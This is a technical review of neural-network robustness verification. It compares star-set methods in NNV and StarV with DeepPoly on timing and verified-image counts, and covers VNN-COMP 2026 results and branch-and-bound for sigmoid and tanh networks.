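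Intermediate settings were less attractive. Over 15 time steps, the same network took 70 seconds with all the LPs and 114 seconds with a factor of 0.5. The factor of 0.5 also reduced the number of proved cases from 25 to 17. It may have been slower because looser ranges make more neurons appear to cross zero, and each of these neurons adds a variable and three constraints to every later LP.

The current NNV documentation still includes this older option. VeriVITAL's *reachOptions Reference* lists the relaxation factor but has no entry for RStar. Tumlin and colleagues also include a family of "relax" methods in NNV3 and trace relaxed reachability to version 2.0 of the tool.

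### Recurrent networks and StarV

Choi and colleagues named LSTM and GRU networks as a next step. These recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Their gates multiply the output of a sigmoid by another value, often the output of a tanh. The product sigmoid(x) · tanh(y) depends on two inputs, so its graph is a surface, and lines around a single curve are not enough to bound it.

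In *StarV* (2025), Tran, Choi and colleagues presented a Python tool that encloses such combined activations in three dimensions and stores the sets as sparse stars to save memory. Users can find neuron ranges with LPs or estimates, and can remove variables from the star according to their depth.

Tran and colleagues tested StarV on one LSTM and one GRU network trained on MNIST, with changes of up to epsilon to the inputs at two time steps. Finding the ranges with LPs proved the most cases for both networks. The version that estimated the ranges and used fewer variables proved the fewest of StarV's versions, but it scaled better and used less memory.

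Among the other tools, auto_LiRPA, a library that propagates linear bounds through many kinds of network, proved as many cases as StarV's LP version at small values of epsilon, but fell behind as epsilon grew. On the LSTM network with an epsilon of 0.025, StarV proved more cases than auto_LiRPA even with estimated ranges. *POPQORN*, an earlier method that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest change that could alter a recurrent network's answer, was the most conservative. The tools also enclose the surfaces differently, so these results don't isolate the effect of using LPs to find ranges. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, a later paper by Lin, Chen and colleagues, works on making such enclosures tighter.

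StarV's fast setting seems closer to the 2021 method than to RStar. Tran and colleagues count the 2023 sigmoid paper among the work that StarV reimplements, but the tool's list of reachability methods does not include RStar. They also cite *Reachability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2025 article by Choi, Li and others in *Nonlinear Analysis: Hybrid Systems*.

StarV can also calculate how likely a network is to violate a property when its inputs follow a truncated Gaussian distribution. This works only for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, for which the tool can split the reachable set exactly and add up the probabilities of the unsafe pieces. It therefore excludes sigmoid and tanh networks, LSTMs and GRUs.

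## How many images were verified, and how long it took

To measure the trade between speed and tightness, Choi and colleagues ran the methods on twelve image classifiers. Six classify MNIST digits and six classify CIFAR10 images, small colour photographs in ten categories such as ship, truck and bird. For each dataset there are sigmoid and tanh networks in three sizes:

- small, with two hidden layers and 200 hidden neurons in total;
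- medium, with six hidden layers and 900 neurons;
- large, with four hidden layers and 1,600 neurons.

The MNIST networks classified at least 94.9% of test images correctly. The CIFAR10 networks classified at most 43.67% correctly, so the CIFAR10 results are for rather weak classifiers.

For each network, Choi and colleagues picked 100 random images that the network labelled correctly and that at least one method could verify at an epsilon of 0.01. Because this excludes images that no method could verify, the counts don't estimate how often the networks are robust, and the gaps between methods probably look larger than they would in an ordinary sample. The rule is also odd for the large CIFAR10 networks, which the team tested only up to an epsilon of 0.0025 for tanh and 0.005 for sigmoid. If at least one method could verify each image at 0.01, there was little reason to test only smaller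 values, and the paper doesn't explain the choice.

All runs used a desktop computer with an eight-core Intel processor, without parallel computation. A method timed out if it needed more than five hours for 100 images, or 180 seconds per image. The star methods ran in NNV, and DeepPoly ran in ERAN, a toolbox that eth-sri publishes on GitHub.

### Running times

The table gives the time in seconds for 100 images on five of the twelve networks.

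| Network and epsilon | Original star | RStar4 | RStar2 | DeepPoly | RStar0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST tanh, 0.010 | 1,960 | 26.4 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Medium MNIST tanh, 0.010 | timed out | 369 | 215 | 75 | 7.0 |
| Large MNIST tanh, 0.010 | timed out | 2,490 | 1,453 | 243 | 23 |
| Small CIFAR10 sigmoid, 0.004 | 6,881 | 81 | 53 | 25 | 2.0 |
| Large CIFAR10 tanh, 0.0001 | timed out | 14,710 | 5,620 | 845 | 31 |

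The original star method finished only on the four small networks, so every speed-up over it was measured on those. Choi and colleagues report that RStar4 was 51 times faster on average. In individual runs it was 36 to 85 times faster.

The largest speed-up in the paper, 3,528 times, is for RStar0 on the small CIFAR10 sigmoid network, but RStar0 verified only two images on that network at an epsilon of 0.014.

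The time-outs on the medium networks show that there were more LPs and that each took longer to solve. On the small MNIST tanh network, the original method solved 200 LPs per image for the second hidden layer, each taking at most about 0.1 seconds. A medium network with its neurons spread evenly over six layers needs 1,500 LPs per image after the first layer. At the same speed, 100 images would have taken about 14,700 seconds, within the time limit.

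A variant called AbsDom LP gives the clearest measurement of how much time back-substitution saves. It uses the same two lines as RStar2 but finds the ranges with LPs, which in theory should give the same ranges. On the small MNIST tanh network at 0.010, it took 2,313 seconds, 173 times as long as RStar2. On the MNIST networks where it finished, it verified at most one more image than RStar2, and that difference disappeared when RStar2 used the same LP solver.

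On the large CIFAR10 tanh network, RStar4 took 14,710 seconds in total, or 147 seconds per image, which is not far below the time limit. RStar0 does the same back-substitution and took only 31 seconds in total, so almost all of RStar4's time must have gone into building the star and solving the LPs of the final check.

The times on this network are also erratic. RStar4 took between 9,362 and 15,664 seconds, with no steady trend as epsilon grew. RStar2's times at epsilon values of 0.0015 and 0.0020 are identical to the hundredth of a second, probably because of a copying error.

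RStar0 was up to 46 times faster than DeepPoly, even though both use the same lines and the same substitution. Merging each layer's weights and activation saves about half the steps, so most of the difference probably comes from the software. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to stay sound despite floating-point rounding, and this takes extra computation. Choi and colleagues describe no such safeguard for RStar.

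### Images verified

Choi and colleagues show the number of verified images in charts and summarise the differences as percentages. RStar4 verified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly. The original star method verified at most 17% more than RStar4 on MNIST and at most 1% more on CIFAR10. It isn't clear whether these percentages are shares of the 100 images or relative increases.

Choi and colleagues conclude from the 1% figure that RStar4 keeps its precision on the larger dataset. But that figure comes from small networks with two hidden layers. Both methods find exact ranges in the first layer, so RStar4's ranges can be looser only in the second. In a medium network they can be looser in five layers, with each layer adding to the error of the one before. The original method timed out on the medium networks, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

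RStar0 verified at most 5% fewer images than DeepPoly on the MNIST networks and the medium and large CIFAR10 tanh networks. The gap was larger on the small CIFAR10 tanh network, and RStar0 did very badly on the CIFAR10 sigmoid networks.

### Does DeepPoly look only at output ranges?

Choi and colleagues attribute DeepPoly's lower counts to its final check, which they say tests robustness using the range of each output separately, as RStar0 does. Singh and colleagues published a different procedure for DeepPoly.

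To show that one label always scores higher than another, DeepPoly introduces a variable for the difference between their outputs and back-substitutes it to the inputs. The network is robust if this difference has a positive lower bound for every wrong label. In Singh and colleagues' ReLU example, the separate output ranges allow a difference as low as −1, but back-substitution gives a lower bound of 1, which completes the proof.

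The 2023 results suggest that ERAN ran this check too. DeepPoly and RStar0 have the same neuron ranges, so if both used only output ranges, they should verify the same images apart from rounding effects. But DeepPoly verified clearly more images on the CIFAR10 sigmoid networks.

If so, the explanation for the 40% gap is wrong. With the difference check, DeepPoly should verify the same images as RStar2, because both use the same ranges and the same two lines per neuron, and with two lines, back-substitution finds the same extreme values as an LP. Only RStar4, with its extra lines, could then have an advantage over DeepPoly. Choi and colleagues conclude that RStar2 is also more precise than DeepPoly, but nothing in the published algorithms explains why it would be.

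DeepPoly verified fewer images than RStar0 in four cases: on the medium CIFAR10 tanh network at an epsilon of 0.008, and on the large one at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0015. This is another sign that something went wrong in the DeepPoly runs, because bounding a difference directly is at least as tight as subtracting two ranges, so the published algorithm should never do worse than RStar0. Choi and colleagues suspect a bug in DeepPoly, but a mismatch in how the two tools received the networks or images, or the allowance for rounding, could also explain the result. The cause may also have lowered DeepPoly's counts in other runs, so I would not read the 40% as a measure of how much better star sets are.

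Comparisons within NNV are safer because the variants share most of their code. The gap between RStar4 and RStar2 shows how much the extra lines contribute to the final check, and the gap between RStar2 and RStar0 shows how much the star adds to a box. Outside NNV, Choi and colleagues did not test ERAN's RefinePoly, which eth-sri describes as DeepPoly combined with LP refinement and joint enclosures of several neurons.

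### NNV in the 2026 competition

Verifiers now compete every year on common benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the results of 13 entries. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

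On the 24 benchmarks of the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed, and NNV came fifth with 1,150 points and no wrong answers.

NNV's developers adapt its settings to each benchmark, but the usual sequence is:

1. It runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample.
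2. If it finds none, it tries the older relaxed method from 2021, which solves LPs for only some neurons.
3. If the proof fails, it tries a tighter approximation that first estimates ranges with zonotopes, which are stars whose weights have only separate limits.
4. Where possible, it ends with exact analysis.

The last step cannot be used with sigmoid or tanh layers. NNV also has a probabilistic mode for large networks, which Tumlin and colleagues describe as sampling instead of fully analyzing the input set. Its guarantees are statistical, so it is not sound in the sense used for the star methods. It is the only part of NNV that uses a graphics processor (GPU).

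RStar does not appear in this sequence, so the competition is not a test of it.

### Splitting a curve

The winner can keep refining its bounds on a curved activation after its first attempt fails, using branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended this approach, previously used mostly for ReLU networks, to sigmoid, tanh and other functions. Its framework, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN.

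If a proof fails and a tanh neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, the verifier can split the range at 0 and check each half separately. The total area enclosed by DeepPoly's lines then falls from 1.37 to 0.34, which also narrows the ranges in later layers. If the property holds in both cases, the proof is complete. If either case fails, the verifier splits again, at the same neuron or another.

Unlike ReLU, which has a natural cut at zero, a curve has no obvious place to cut, and the midpoint of the input range can be a poor choice. For tanh between −1 and 5, DeepPoly's lines enclose an area of 10.6. Cutting at the midpoint, 2, reduces the area to 4.6, while cutting at 1 reduces it to 1.8. Searching for a good point at every neuron during a proof would be slow, so GenBaB optimises the points in advance and stores them in a lookup table.

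The number of cases can double with each round of cuts, so the verifier must compute bounds quickly. α,β-CROWN does this on a GPU with linear bound propagation, the family of methods that includes back-substitution. It tightens the bounds by adjusting its lines with gradient ascent and adding constraints called cutting planes. GenBaB can also split functions of several variables, such as the multiplications in LSTMs and vision transformers.

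### Results on networks with sigmoids

Ladner and colleagues list sigmoids in four of the benchmarks:

- dist_shift joins an MNIST classifier to a network that generates sheared versions of a digit. The verifier has to prove that the label stays correct.
- ml4acopf concerns a network that predicts settings for a power grid. A second part, with sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines, calculates how far the predictions violate physical and operating limits.
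- nn4sys contains networks for database indexing, estimating the size of query results and choosing video quality.
- yolo concerns a reduced object detector. Its sigmoid label is doubtful, because the same row of the overview gives 1 to 308 inputs, while the description gives an image of 52 × 52 pixels with three colour channels.

The next table shows how many cases each tool settled, by proof or by counterexample. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting.

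| Benchmark | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 57 | 61 |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 31 | 26 |
| yolo | 72 | 66 | 64 | not listed | 8 |

NNV entered every benchmark in the regular track, and Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on all cases, so NNV's absence from the yolo results presumably means it solved none of those cases.

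On the other three benchmarks, NNV performed about as well as SuperSimple, and the leaders were far ahead on two of them. SuperSimple uses the same basic kind of bounds as α,β-CROWN, so splitting probably accounts for much of the difference. It can't account for all of it, because α,β-CROWN also had more ways to tighten its bounds and ran on a machine with a GPU, which SuperSimple's machine lacked.

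The scores also depend on more than how a tool handles sigmoids. In ml4acopf, a tool has to bound sines, cosines and squares as well. Some of the nn4sys networks may have no sigmoids, since nnenum, a star-set verifier for ReLU networks, proved 22 of the cases.

On dist_shift, five tools besides α,β-CROWN settled all 72 cases. One of them was n2v, a Python successor to NNV from the same university. It offers star sets, zonotopes and boxes, and solves its LPs in batches. NNV's 15 unsettled cases may therefore be due more to its software or settings than to any limit of star sets.
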